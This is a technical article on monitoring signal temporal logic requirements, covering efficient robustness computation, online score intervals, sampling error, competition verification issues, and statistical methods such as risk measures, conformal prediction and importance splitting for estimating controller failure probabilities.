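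Applying the recursive rules from the root downward gives the same result but repeats work, because neighbouring windows share readings. For B, it would evaluate the predicate 21 times instead of 9. With three nested operators whose intervals each hold 1,000 readings, it would evaluate the predicate a billion times.

"Not", "and" and "or" need one operation per moment. The temporal operators need more, because each of their scores is the smallest or largest value in a window that slides along the trace.

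### The sliding window

One competition benchmark has five cars driving in a row. Its requirement G[0,70] F[0,30] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 15) means the distance between the last two cars must reach 15 at least once in every 30-second window. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, there are 7,001 windows of 3,001 readings each, and searching every window separately takes about 21 million comparisons.

A method that Daniel Lemire published in 2006 needs at most two comparisons per reading, or about 20,000 here. Once a reading arrives that is at least as large as an older one, the older one can never again be the only maximum, because it also leaves the window sooner. The program can forget it. It keeps the remaining candidates in a queue, oldest and largest first, and does the following for each new reading:

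1. Remove the value at the front if it is now outside the window.
2. Remove values from the back for as long as they are no larger than the new reading.
3. Add the new reading at the back.
4. Return the value at the front, which is the maximum.

For the inner part of requirement B, the window holds three readings:

| Second | New d − 10 | Values that leave the queue | Queue | Maximum of the last three |
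|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| 1 | 2 | – | 4, 2 | – |
| 2 | −1 | – | 4, 2, −1 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 (too old) | 2, −1, −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 (too old), −2, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | −0.5 | – | 3, −0.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3, 0.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 (too old), 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The outer "always" takes the smallest number in the last column, which is 1, the same score as before.

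The queue took 10 comparisons, against 14 for searching the seven windows separately. The saving is small because the windows are short, and it grows with longer windows because the queue needs at most an average of two comparisons per reading, whatever the window's length. Every comparison either removes a value from the queue or ends step 2 for that reading, and each of these happens at most once for each reading. For a sliding minimum, the program reverses all the signs.

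### Signals between the readings, and "until"

Simulators often take small steps when the system changes quickly and large ones when it doesn't. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler adapted the queue to such unevenly spaced recordings in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (2013). Their method connects the readings with straight lines and scores the resulting continuous signal. The largest value in a window is then either at a reading inside the window or at one of its ends, where the program has to interpolate. The queue changes only when a reading enters or leaves the window, so the program can jump from one such event to the next.

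"Until" with a deadline looks harder, because it combines a sliding maximum with a minimum over a stretch of varying length. Donzé and colleagues replace it with simpler operators:

φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ has the same score as F[a,b] φ₂ ∧ G[0,a] (φ₁ U φ₂)

The "until" on the right has no deadline, because the deadline is in the "eventually", so the program can score that "until" in one pass from the end of the recording to the start. At the last reading, the score is the smaller of φ₁'s score and φ₂'s score. At every earlier reading, the program takes the larger of φ₂'s score at that reading and the "until" score at the next reading, then keeps the smaller of that result and φ₁'s score at that reading.

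For (d ≥ 8) U (d ≥ 10) on the cruise-controller trace, the pass gives scores of 2, 2, 1.5, 3, 3, 0 and 0 at seconds 8 down to 2. At second 2, F[0,2] (d ≥ 10) has score 1 and the unbounded until has score 0. The score of (d ≥ 8) U[0,2] (d ≥ 10) is the smaller of the two, 0, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Two formulas that are true of the same traces can have different scores, so the replacement needs a proof. If the original formula and its replacement had scores of 1 and 3, subtracting 2 from every score of φ₁ and φ₂ would lower them to −1 and 1, because both formulas use only minimums and maximums of those scores. By soundness, one formula would then be false and the other true, which is impossible for equivalent formulas.

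The replacement relies on the stricter convention for "until", which the pass follows and in which φ₁ must still hold when φ₂ becomes true. Suppose φ₂ is true at seconds 0 and 1 and φ₁ is never true. Under the looser convention, φ₁ U[1,1] φ₂ is false at second 0 because φ₁ doesn't hold there, but the replacement is true because φ₂ already makes φ₁ U φ₂ true at both seconds. When the interval starts at 0, as in BLTL, the replacement also works under the looser convention.

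### How long it takes

For each operator, the method of Donzé and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of points in the signals it combines. That number can grow on the way up the tree. When two straight lines cross, the lower of the two has a bend at the crossing, where neither signal had a point. The total time is therefore at most proportional to

|φ| · cᵏ · n

where |φ| is the number of nodes in the tree, n is the number of points in the recording, c is a constant and k is the largest number of "and" and "until" operators on any path from the root to a leaf.

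Donzé and colleagues construct formulas whose score signals double in size with each level of nesting, so a better proof could not remove the exponential factor. On random signals and random formulas with k = 20, the final signal had from 0.01 to more than 10,000 times as many points as the original. They expect people to write much simpler formulas, since deeply nested operators are hard to understand. If the monitor uses only evenly spaced readings, without connecting them with lines, crossings add no points and the exponential factor disappears.

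They compared Breach, the toolbox that contains their method, with DP-TaLiRo, an earlier program. For signals with 100,000 points, the times were:

| Operator | DP-TaLiRo (s) | Breach (s) |
|---|---|---|
| F[1,2] | 16.6 | 0.019 |
| F[1,31] | 27.3 | 0.021 |
| U[1,2] | 486 | 0.228 |
| U[1,31] | 505 | 0.222 |

Making the interval 30 times as long barely changed Breach's running time. For signals with 100 points, DP-TaLiRo was faster on "eventually", but both tools took about 3 milliseconds or less. Part of the difference on long signals may come from the distance calculations that DP-TaLiRo does for each predicate, though Donzé and colleagues consider these calculations too simple in their tests to explain the whole difference.

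### An interval of possible scores during a run

Before a run ends, some readings are missing, so the monitor in *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) returns an interval that contains every score the finished trace could have. A reading that has arrived counts as an interval with a single value, while a future reading counts as the whole range of values the predicate can take. The monitor then applies the usual robustness rules to the lower and upper ends separately, except that "not" flips the sign of each end and swaps the two.

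Suppose the gap always stays between 0 and 50 metres. At second 4 of the cruise-controller trace, the smallest value of d − 5 so far is 3. Future readings of d − 5 could be anywhere from −5 to 45. The score of requirement A is the smallest value of d − 5 over the whole run, so it lies in [−5, 3].

For requirement B, a future value of d − 10 lies in [−10, 40]. The windows that matter at second 4 are:

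| Window (seconds) | Values of d − 10 | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4, 2, −1 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 2, −1, −2 | 2 |
| 2–4 | −1, −2, 1 | 1 |
| 3–5 | −2, 1, unknown | [1, 40] |
| 4–6 | 1, unknown, unknown | [1, 40] |
| 5–7 | all unknown | [−10, 40] |
| 6–8 | all unknown | [−10, 40] |

The smallest lower end is −10 and the smallest upper end is 1, so B's score lies in [−10, 1]. The rest of the run can't raise the score above 1, because the recovery at second 4 has already fixed one window's maximum.

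Repeating the calculation after every reading gives:

| Second | Gap (m) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | [−5, 9] | [−10, 40] |
| 1 | 12 | [−5, 7] | [−10, 40] |
| 2 | 9 | [−5, 4] | [−10, 4] |
| 3 | 8 | [−5, 3] | [−10, 2] |
| 4 | 11 | [−5, 3] | [−10, 1] |
| 5 | 13 | [−5, 3] | [−10, 1] |
| 6 | 9.5 | [−5, 3] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 7 | 10.5 | [−5, 3] | [0.5, 1] |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

New readings can shrink an interval but never widen it. The verdict is final as soon as the interval lies entirely above 0 or entirely below it. For B this happens at second 7, when the rewriting monitor also reached its verdict. The exact score is known one second later, so a simulation that stops once the verdict is final leaves the score uncertain, here between 0.5 and 1.

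If the gap at second 4 had been 9.9 metres, B's interval would have become [−10, −0.1], so the violation would be certain but its final severity would still be unknown.

The range of future values affects only how informative the interval is. If the signal is unbounded, the interval can be infinite on one side and still determine the verdict. In an example from the docs.rs page for *mstlo*, a monitoring library for Rust and Python, x must stay above 5 for two seconds. After a first reading of 7, the score lies between −∞ and 2. After a second reading of 4, it lies between −∞ and −1, so the requirement is violated whatever the later readings are.

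Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give exactly the interval from the lowest possible score to the highest. Their proof shows only that the interval contains every possible score, and the interval can be too wide. For example, at a future moment, the score of d ≥ 5 ∨ ¬(d ≥ 5) is the larger of d − 5 and 5 − d, which is never negative. But the rules bound each half separately, as if the gap d could differ between them, and return [−5, 45]. The extra width can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong.

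Without time bounds, the interval may never narrow. For G F(d ≥ 10), any finite recording leaves every score possible. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore define a second score that uses only the readings so far, and prove that a monitor can update it using an amount of memory that doesn't depend on the trace's length. For G F(d ≥ 10), this score is the latest value of d − 10. This is the numerical version of De Giacomo and Vardi's observation that such a formula depends only on the last state of a finite trace.

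### Simulation time saved

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the intervals on an industrial model of a diesel engine, in which one second of operation takes five seconds to simulate. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of five versions of two requirements, one limiting how far a signal overshoots and the other how long it takes to settle:

| Requirement | Runs that ended early | Hours without early stopping | Hours with it |
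|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, version 1 | 801 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Overshoot, version 2 | 239 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Overshoot, version 3 | 0 | 33.38 | 33.44 |
| Settling, version 1 | 595 | 33.4 | 27.0 |
| Settling, version 2 | 417 | 33.4 | 30.6 |

Version 3 of the overshoot requirement needs the whole trace, so its extra 0.06 hours is time spent on monitoring, less than 0.2% of the total. The time saved depends on both how many runs are stopped and when they stop. Stopping 417 runs for the last requirement saved no more time than stopping 239 runs for another.

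They also tested the monitor on robot simulations from an online course, where the monitor checks students' programs for typical faults. One formula, F[0,60] G[0,5] (bump), detects a robot that stays pressed against an obstacle for five seconds. Early stopping cut the simulation time for this fault from 296 to 240 minutes. The monitor took about 4.5 minutes, whereas recomputing everything at each step would have taken 200 minutes.

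Deshmukh and colleagues report that the monitor takes less than 1% of the simulation time, but their measurements include exceptions. In one hill-climbing test, early stopping saved 6 minutes of simulation while the monitor took about 25 minutes to run. Early stopping is therefore most useful when simulation is slow, as with the diesel engine.

The mstlo library lets users choose among these approaches. It can wait for the full horizon and return a verdict or a score, return a verdict as soon as it is final, or return an interval after every reading. It also uses Lemire's method. Its developers report higher throughput than existing tools but publish no figures with the claim.

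### What the interval hides after a violation

The upper end of an interval never rises, so one bad moment can hide later ones. Suppose the gap is 4 metres at second 3, 12 metres at second 4 and 4.5 metres at second 5. The upper end of A's interval is −1 at all three seconds. Someone who watches only that number can't tell that the car recovered and then came too close again.

*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) proposes monitors that report how far the present moment contributes to a violation. One version of the approach, CauMon, gives a yes-or-no result, and another returns a number. For requirement A, this contribution reduces to the current value of d − 5, which in this example is −1, then 7, then −0.5. These values show both the recovery and the second violation. The smallest of them so far still gives the usual upper end.

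The extra detail is most useful to a program that must react at every step. CRLFal, a new entrant in this year's falsification competition, trains a neural network to choose inputs that cause violations, and uses the numbers from CauMon to reward the network during the run.

### Using a model to predict the rest of the run

The intervals above allow the gap to jump from 10.5 metres to 0 within a second, which a real gap can't do. Suppose the gap can change by at most 4 metres per second. At second 7 it is 10.5 metres, so at second 8 it will be at least 6.5. The score of requirement A then lies in [1.5, 3] instead of [−5, 3], and the verdict is final one second before the horizon.

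With a full model of the system, a monitor can check whether any permitted sequence of control inputs could still satisfy the formula. The monitor in Han, Li and Yin (2026), *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*, returns "violated" if none could and "feasible" otherwise. Han and colleagues leave computing an interval of scores to future work.

The main example is a heated room. From any moment in the first ten minutes, the temperature must return to between 20 and 25 °C within five minutes. In the model, it is 0 °C outside, and a room at 12 °C with the heater at full power reaches 14.7, 17.1, 19.1 and 20.8 °C after one, two, three and four minutes. If the deadline is three minutes away, a violation is already certain, and a monitor that uses the model can raise the alarm. A monitor without the model would wait for the deadline, because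 it cannot rule out that the room will reach 20 °C in the next minute.

The monitor does most of its computation before the run. Working backward from the last time step, it computes the set of states from which the formula can still be satisfied, for every possible history of true and false predicates. During the run, it only checks whether the current state is in the set for the history so far. The advance computation can be very large, because the number of histories can double with every time step for each predicate in the formula.

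Han and colleagues prove that the monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations. The proof assumes that the sets are exact, but their case studies approximate them on a grid. "Feasible" means only that some sequence of inputs would work, and a neural controller might choose a different one. For sampling, only the verdict "violated" justifies stopping a run, and only if the model describes the simulated system correctly.

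A neural network can also learn to predict the verdict from past runs, but the prediction may be wrong, and a missing sensor value can make it worse. In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) build a network from logic gates that have a third value for "unknown". If all its gates are of a suitable type, replacing a known input with an unknown one can change a verdict to "unknown" but never from "true" to "false" or the reverse. This limits the harm from missing inputs, but the predictions can still be wrong, so counting them as final verdicts would bias the estimate of p.

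### What happens between two samples

The score of a recording is computed from the readings, but the requirement usually applies to the car at every moment. Suppose the gap must never fall below 7.9 metres. The lowest of the nine readings in the cruise-controller trace is 8 metres, so the requirement has a positive score of 0.1. But the gap was 9, 8 and 11 metres at seconds 2, 3 and 4, and a parabola through these three points reaches its minimum of 7.875 metres at second 2.75. If the gap followed that curve, the car violated the requirement between two readings. Connecting the readings with straight lines doesn't reveal this, because a straight line never goes below the lower of its two ends.

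For a simple formula, the error always has the same direction. Leaving out moments can only raise the minimum that "always" takes and lower the maximum that "eventually" takes. A monitor that reads too few samples therefore misses violations of G[0,8] (d ≥ 7.9) and reports false violations of F[0,8] (d ≥ 14.1). Running more simulations doesn't reduce this error, because every run has it.

Fainekos and Pappas show how to rule the error out. Their method needs a limit E(δ) on how much the signal can change within δ seconds. If the gap changes by at most L metres per second, then E(δ) = L·δ. They also require the readings to be evenly spaced, with a step that divides every time bound in the formula exactly. If all intervals start at 0, as in requirements A and B, then

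sampled score − E(step) ≤ score of the continuous signal ≤ sampled score + E(step)

"Until" again needs the stricter rule. Formulas whose intervals start later also need a recording that runs at least slightly past the horizon.

One reading per second is too few for the cruise controller. The gap fell by 3.5 metres between seconds 5 and 6, so L is at least 3.5 and E(1) is at least 3.5 metres. Requirement A has a score of only 3, so the inequality does not rule out a violation between readings. With ten readings per second and a limit of 5 metres per second, E(0.1) would be 0.5 metres. If B still had a sampled score of 1, its continuous score would be between 0.5 and 1.5, and the verdict would be certain.

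The condition is conservative. No moment of the run is more than half a second from a reading, so for a plain "always" such as requirement A, a limit of 6 metres per second would be enough to rule out a violation.

For readings that aren't evenly spaced, Fainekos and Pappas prove a different result. The monitor checks a stricter version of the formula, in which every "eventually" interval is shorter by one step at both ends and every "always" interval is longer by one step at both ends. If the stricter version has a score above E(step), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula. If it doesn't, nothing follows. A step shorter than a third of the shortest interval in the formula is short enough. They tried this on three signals, each with its own formula:

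| Signal | Longest step | E(step) | Sampled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin t + sin 2t | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.743 |
| the same, with noise of at most 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.737 |
| output of a feedback controller | 0.045 | 0.218 | 0.237 |

In all three cases the score exceeds the limit, so the continuous signal satisfies the formula. The larger score in the second row allows a larger step. But noise can make two readings differ by 0.2 however close together they are, so more frequent sampling can't certify a score below 0.2 for that signal. For the controller, readings every 0.01 seconds also show that the continuous score is between 0.189 and 0.286.

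The limit on the step also prevents a less obvious mistake. In another example by Fainekos and Pappas, the formula is G[2.2,4.2] p, the signal ends at 2.4 seconds and the last reading is at 2 seconds. No reading falls in the interval, so none violates p, and the monitor returns "true" without checking anything. With "eventually", the same gap would produce "false". One of the competition's requirements uses F[0.001,0.1], which covers about a tenth of a second, to express that a car has just changed gear. Readings every 0.01 seconds fall in this interval ten times, but readings every 0.2 seconds would miss it.

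### Violations that the competition couldn't confirm

In the falsification competition, each tool submits inputs that it reports as causing a violation. Khandait and colleagues then rerun these inputs and check the results with an independent program. Some of the reported violations failed this check.

One cause was the gap between readings. The tool FalCAuN converts each run into a short sequence of symbols so that it can apply automata methods, and it ignores some of what happens between the points it observes. The check rejected some of the violations FalCAuN reported for a requirement about the five cars, G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8). This requires that, from any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 apart begins within 30 seconds.

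FalCAuN observed this model every five seconds. Suppose the distance is at least 8 from second 1 to second 9, which includes a full five-second stretch such as second 1 to second 6. Of the observed moments 0, 5 and 10, only second 5 falls between seconds 1 and 9, so a monitor that needs two consecutive observations of at least 8 may report a violation that never happened. According to Khandait and colleagues, the current version of FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between observations, which prevents such errors if the formula has no nested temporal operators, but this formula has three.

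Another cause was rounding. In a fuel-control benchmark, the throttle angle must be below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO found violations with angles just under that limit. The competition's file format limits the number of digits to keep files small, so exporting the angles rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected the inputs as invalid. Khandait and colleagues concluded that both programs' results were correct for the values each had used.

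## What do scores add to an estimate of failure probability?

Suppose two cruise controllers each complete 1,000 simulated drives without violating requirement A, G[0,8](d ≥ 5). From the verdicts, we can conclude with 95% confidence that each controller's failure probability is at most 0.3%. But the lowest score is 2.5 metres for one controller and 0.02 metres for the other.

### The distribution of scores

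*On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) treats the robustness score of a random trace as a random variable and estimates its distribution from independent runs. The sampling loop stays the same, except that the monitor records a score as well as a 1 or a 0.

The failure probability is the weight of this distribution below zero, plus an unknown part of any weight at exactly zero:

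P(score < 0) ≤ P(violation) ≤ P(score ≤ 0)

With continuous noise, a score of exactly 0 usually has probability 0, and the two ends are equal. They can differ when the state is a whole number. Bartocci and colleagues simulate the Schlögl model, a set of four chemical reactions, and require F[0,10] G[0,15](X ≥ 300), where X is a number of molecules. A trace can have a score of 0 because X can be exactly 300. Replacing X ≥ 300 with X ≥ 299.5 changes no verdict and makes a score of 0 impossible.

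About 46% of the simulated runs meet this requirement. The scores form two separate peaks, with an average of 169.9 among the satisfying runs and −239.5 among the violating ones. The chemical system has two stable states, one well above the threshold of 300 molecules and one well below it, and each run settles in one of them. The percentage alone would also fit a system that hovers around the threshold and ends up on either side.

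### Why the mean is not a substitute

The overall mean combines the two averages, weighted by how often each case occurs:

0.4552 × 169.89 + 0.5448 × (−239.52) ≈ −53.2

The mean score describes neither stable state, but it often rises with the probability of satisfaction. Bartocci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the two when they varied the threshold and 0.97 when they varied a reaction rate. They warn that the mean can be large even when the probability of satisfaction is small. For example, a system that satisfies the property with a score of +100 in 10% of runs and violates it with a score of −1 in the other 90% has a mean score of 9.1.

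The opposite case matters more for safety. A system that scores +1 in 99% of runs and −50 in 1% has a mean score of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so a positive mean does not rule out rare, severe failures.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this kind. They trained a driving policy in the racing game Mario Kart and required the car to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. After they retrained the policy with a larger penalty for leaving the track, it met the requirement in 99 of 100 runs, up from 8. The average score rose from −17.4 to 0.8, but the worst score stayed at −19.

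These figures fit a score with only two values, +1 for success and −19 for failure, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.8 and 0.08 × 1 − 0.92 × 19 = −17.4. Such a score adds no information to the pass/fail verdict, because its mean is the success rate on another scale. A requirement about which surface the car is on may have no margin to measure, unlike a requirement about distance.

Averages over the failing runs alone are more informative. For another requirement, which forbade accelerating during a sharp turn, retraining cut the failures from 13 to 5 in 100 runs. But the average score among the failures fell from −1.56 to −2.13, meaning the remaining failures were worse on average.

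The mean score is useful in design if something else limits the failure probability. Bartocci and colleagues searched for the reaction rate with the highest mean score and penalised any rate at which fewer than 75% of runs met the requirement. At the rate they found, every run met the requirement and the mean score was 349.

### The worst few per cent

Two summaries borrowed from finance describe the bad end of the distribution. In terms of scores, they are:

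- **Value-at-risk** at level 95%: the highest score that at least 95% of runs reach.
- **Conditional value-at-risk** at level 95%: the average score of the worst 5% of runs.

The 95% value-at-risk and the average score over the worst 5% of runs can differ greatly. If a system scores +1 in 99% of runs and fails with a score of −50 in the other 1%, its 95% value-at-risk is a score of 1, because the failures are too rare to affect it. The worst 5% of runs consist of the failures and four times as many successes, so their average score is (−50 + 4 × 1)/5 = −9.2.

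Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2021), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, applied risk measures to robustness. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the approach to continuous time and to the conditional value-at-risk. They prove that the risk computed from the score is never lower than the risk computed from the exact distance to the nearest violating trace. The proof uses the fact that a satisfying trace's score is at most that distance. They set the distance to 0 for violating traces, so the theorem covers safety margins but not the severity of failures.

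They tested four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two networks learned to imitate the simulator's own controller. The other two used control barrier functions, which mark out a safe set of states that the controller should not leave. In each pair, one network had the full state and the other had less information. Every run began with a random offset of up to 1 metre from the intended path and a random heading error, and the steering was noisy. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the path. Each network drove 1,000 times:

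| Controller | Runs that met the requirement | Mean score (m) | Score that 85% of runs reach (m), with 99% confidence | Mean of the worst 15% (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, full state | 97.5% | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Barrier, full state | 86.3% | 0.56 | −0.14 to 0.13 | −0.29 |
| Imitation, partial state | 0.5% | −0.99 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Barrier, partial state | 36.4% | −0.18 | −0.58 to −0.44 | −0.89 |

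The two columns of means follow from the published bounds, after removing their allowance for sampling error. All scores below −1.25 count as −1.25.

The barrier controller with the full state has the best mean score, but it fails more than five times as often as the imitation controller, and its worst runs are worse. Lindemann and colleagues therefore prefer the imitation controller for this requirement. They also checked a version of the requirement that applies only from second 10 onward. The barrier controller met it in all 1,000 runs, while the imitation controller failed in 2.5% of runs. The barrier controller's failures therefore all began in the first ten seconds, while the car was recovering from its initial offset. If another system can position the car before the network takes over, the barrier controller is the better choice.

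Guarantees about the tail need many runs. To be 99% confident about the score that 85% of runs reach, Lindemann and colleagues add √(ln(200)/2,000) ≈ 0.051 to 0.85 and use the score that 90.1% of their 1,000 recorded runs reach. This is the 99th-lowest score, whereas without the correction they would use the 151st-lowest. At the 95% level, the same correction would require a score that 100.1% of runs reach, which is impossible, so the formula gives no bound with fewer than 1,060 runs. The paper still lists values at this level, but they don't carry the stated confidence.

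The conditional value-at-risk is even harder to bound. With 1,000 runs, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.5 metres, which makes every guaranteed value worse than −1.25, the lowest score possible after clipping. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 metres would take about 233,000 runs. Lindemann and colleagues call these bounds very conservative and drop the measure from the rest of their comparison.

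### A guarantee for the next run

Conformal prediction uses the ranks of past scores to bound the next one. If an engineer runs the finished cruise controller 999 times, a new run has at least a 0.99 probability of scoring no lower than the tenth-lowest of those 999 scores.

If nothing distinguishes the new run from the 999 calibration runs, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks when all the runs are ranked by score. It can score below the tenth-lowest calibration value only if it is among the ten lowest of all 1,000 runs, which has probability at most 10/1,000. In general, a new run scores at least the k-th lowest of n calibration values with probability at least 1 − k/(n+1).

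If the tenth-lowest score for requirement A is 0.4 metres, the next run keeps a gap of at least 5.4 metres with probability at least 0.99. If the score is −0.3, the requirement may fail more than 1% of the time, but the gap still stays at or above 4.7 metres with probability at least 0.99. These results don't depend on the shape of the distribution or the size of the network.

"Nothing distinguishes it" means that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. Independent runs of the same system under the same conditions are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the engineer retrains the network after calibration or the car moves to different roads. It also fails if the engineer tries 20 controllers on the same 999 random scenarios and keeps the one with the best tenth-lowest score, because part of that controller's advantage is luck. A new set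 of calibration runs for the chosen controller solves this last problem.

The 0.99 is an average over calibration sets. For about 46% of sets, a new run falls below the tenth-lowest score with probability greater than 1%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that this probability is at most 1% for the set at hand can use the fifth-lowest score instead. The bounds of Lindemann and colleagues also apply to the particular sample, which is one reason they are stricter.

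The guarantee also averages over driving conditions. If 1% of drives take place in fog, the controller could fall below the bound on every one of them and the 0.99 guarantee would still hold. Calibration runs in fog would give a separate guarantee for those drives.

An engineer can use the same argument to correct a neural network's predictions of a run's final score from its first few seconds. The engineer records how much the predicted score exceeded the true one in each of 999 runs, and subtracts the tenth-largest of these errors from every later prediction. With probability at least 0.99, the corrected prediction for a new run is no higher than its true score. This guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but its large errors make the corrected predictions low. The engineer must choose the prediction time in advance, because choosing the most favourable time afterwards would break the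 exchangeability.

Conformal bounds don't make rare failures cheaper to study. A guarantee of 0.999999 needs at least 999,999 calibration runs.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Suppose a requirement fails with probability p = 0.000001, and an engineer wants an estimate with a relative error of 10%, meaning that its standard deviation is a tenth of p. For plain sampling with n runs, the standard deviation of x/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p and squaring gives the condition

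(1 − p)/(p·n) = 0.1² = 0.01

so n is about 100/p, or 100 million runs. On average, they contain 100 failures.

Importance splitting uses the score to reach failures in stages. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards brought the technique to statistical model checking in 2013. For requirement A, the engineer chooses a falling series of thresholds for the smallest value of d − 5 so far, ending just below 0, and proceeds as follows:

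1. Run N simulations from the start. Stop each one when its score reaches the first threshold, and save the simulator's complete state at that moment.
2. Start N new simulations from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random inputs, and save the state of each one that reaches the next threshold.
3. Repeat this for every remaining threshold.
4. Multiply the fractions of simulations that succeeded at each stage.

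If each of six stages has a success probability of 0.1, the product is 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. Estimating one stage's probability from N simulations gives a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·N) = 9/N. The squared relative errors of independent estimates approximately add when the estimates are multiplied, so the total is 6 × 9/N = 54/N. This total equals 0.01 when N = 5,400 simulations per stage.

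Six stages need 32,400 partial runs, about 3,000 times fewer than the 100 million complete ones. This ideal case assumes that the stages are independent and that all states saved at a threshold are equally likely to lead to failure. The reduction is smaller in real systems because some saved states are more dangerous than others and many later runs descend from the same few earlier runs.

The method requires more of the score than an ordinary robustness calculation does. The monitor must be able to compute the score on a prefix. The score must never rise as the prefix grows, and it must drop below zero when the violation becomes final, so that every failing run passes all the thresholds on the way. The upper end of the interval that Deshmukh and colleagues compute during a run meets these conditions. For requirement A, it is the smallest value of d − 5 so far.

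To reduce computation, the score must also rank prefixes by how close they are to failure. The upper end of the interval does this badly for requirement B, G[0,6] F[0,2] (d ≥ 10). At second 3 of the cruise-controller trace, after gaps of 9 and 8 metres, one more low reading would violate the requirement, but the upper end is still 2 because the gap was 12 metres two seconds earlier. A third low reading of 9.9 metres would drop it from 2 to −0.1 in one step, skipping every threshold in between. A better score for B would also depend on the number of consecutive low readings.

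With fixed thresholds, a bad ranking leaves the estimate correct on average but can make a single estimate very misleading. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failure probability comes from gaps that shrink gradually, and the other half from a sensor fault in the first second that takes the car straight through all six thresholds. With 5,400 simulations in the first stage, there is a 99.7% chance that none has this fault. The final estimate is then around one in two million, half the true value. In the other 0.3% of cases, one simulation in 5,400 goes straight to failure, and the estimate is almost 190 times too high. An engineer who repeats the whole procedure ten times will probably get ten similar estimates, all about half the true value.

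Splitting also needs randomness after the restart. Many simulations of neural controllers draw a random initial state and then run deterministically, so every copy of a saved state would continue identically. The same happens if the engineer restores the random-number generator's state along with the rest of the simulator.

For a deterministic system, the engineer can branch on the inputs instead, which is called subset simulation. The method takes an initial state whose complete run scored below the current threshold, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the change only if the new run also scores below the threshold. The rule for proposing and accepting changes must preserve the original distribution of initial states, or the product of the fractions no longer estimates p. Each step needs a complete run, and because successive samples resemble each other, the method needs more than 5,400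 runs per stage for the same accuracy.

### Part-X: mapping the inputs that fail

Falsification tools search for a failing input, and if they don't find one, an engineer usually can't conclude anything. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) uses the score to estimate what share of all permitted inputs would fail. It assumes a deterministic system, so each input has one score.

Part-X fits Gaussian processes to the scores. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested input and gives a standard deviation for the prediction, which is small near tested inputs and larger far from them. Part-X begins with the whole box of permitted inputs and repeats these steps:

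1. Simulate some inputs in each undecided region, including inputs that the model expects to score low, and fit a separate model to each region.
2. Mark a region as satisfying if even the pessimistic predictions there are above zero, and as violating if even the optimistic ones are below zero.
3. Cut each remaining region in two and continue, until the simulations run out or the regions reach a minimum size.

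Part-X also keeps sampling the regions it has marked, and reopens them if new scores contradict the mark. Fitting a separate Gaussian process to each region helps when the score jumps between regions, as it does when a small change in the input makes the controller switch to a different manoeuvre, but the score still has to be smooth within each region. The error bounds also assume that the parameters of each Gaussian process are known, although Part-X estimates them from the same data.

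Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs are the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times for each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations each time, and compared it with uniform random sampling:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X: repetitions with a failure | Uniform sampling: repetitions with a failure | Part-X: failing inputs per million | Part-X: upper bound per million |
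|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

At 2,300 feet, uniform sampling gives nearly the same share, 679 per million. When failures are rarer, Part-X finds them in more repetitions. Its advantage is probably larger than the table suggests, because uniform sampling seems to have used more samples. Pedrielli and colleagues report 250,000 uniform samples, apparently for each of the 50 repetitions. If 250,000 were the total, the six repetitions with a failure at 2,338.2 feet would mean at least 24 failures per million, but the paper lists 0.8.

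The estimates made without any observed failures depend on the model. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's upper bound is 0.048 per million, whereas 250,000 uniform samples without a failure support only a bound of about 12 per million. Part-X's bound is tighter because it uses the lowest score, which is more than 11 feet above zero, and relies on the assumption that the score doesn't drop sharply between the tested inputs.

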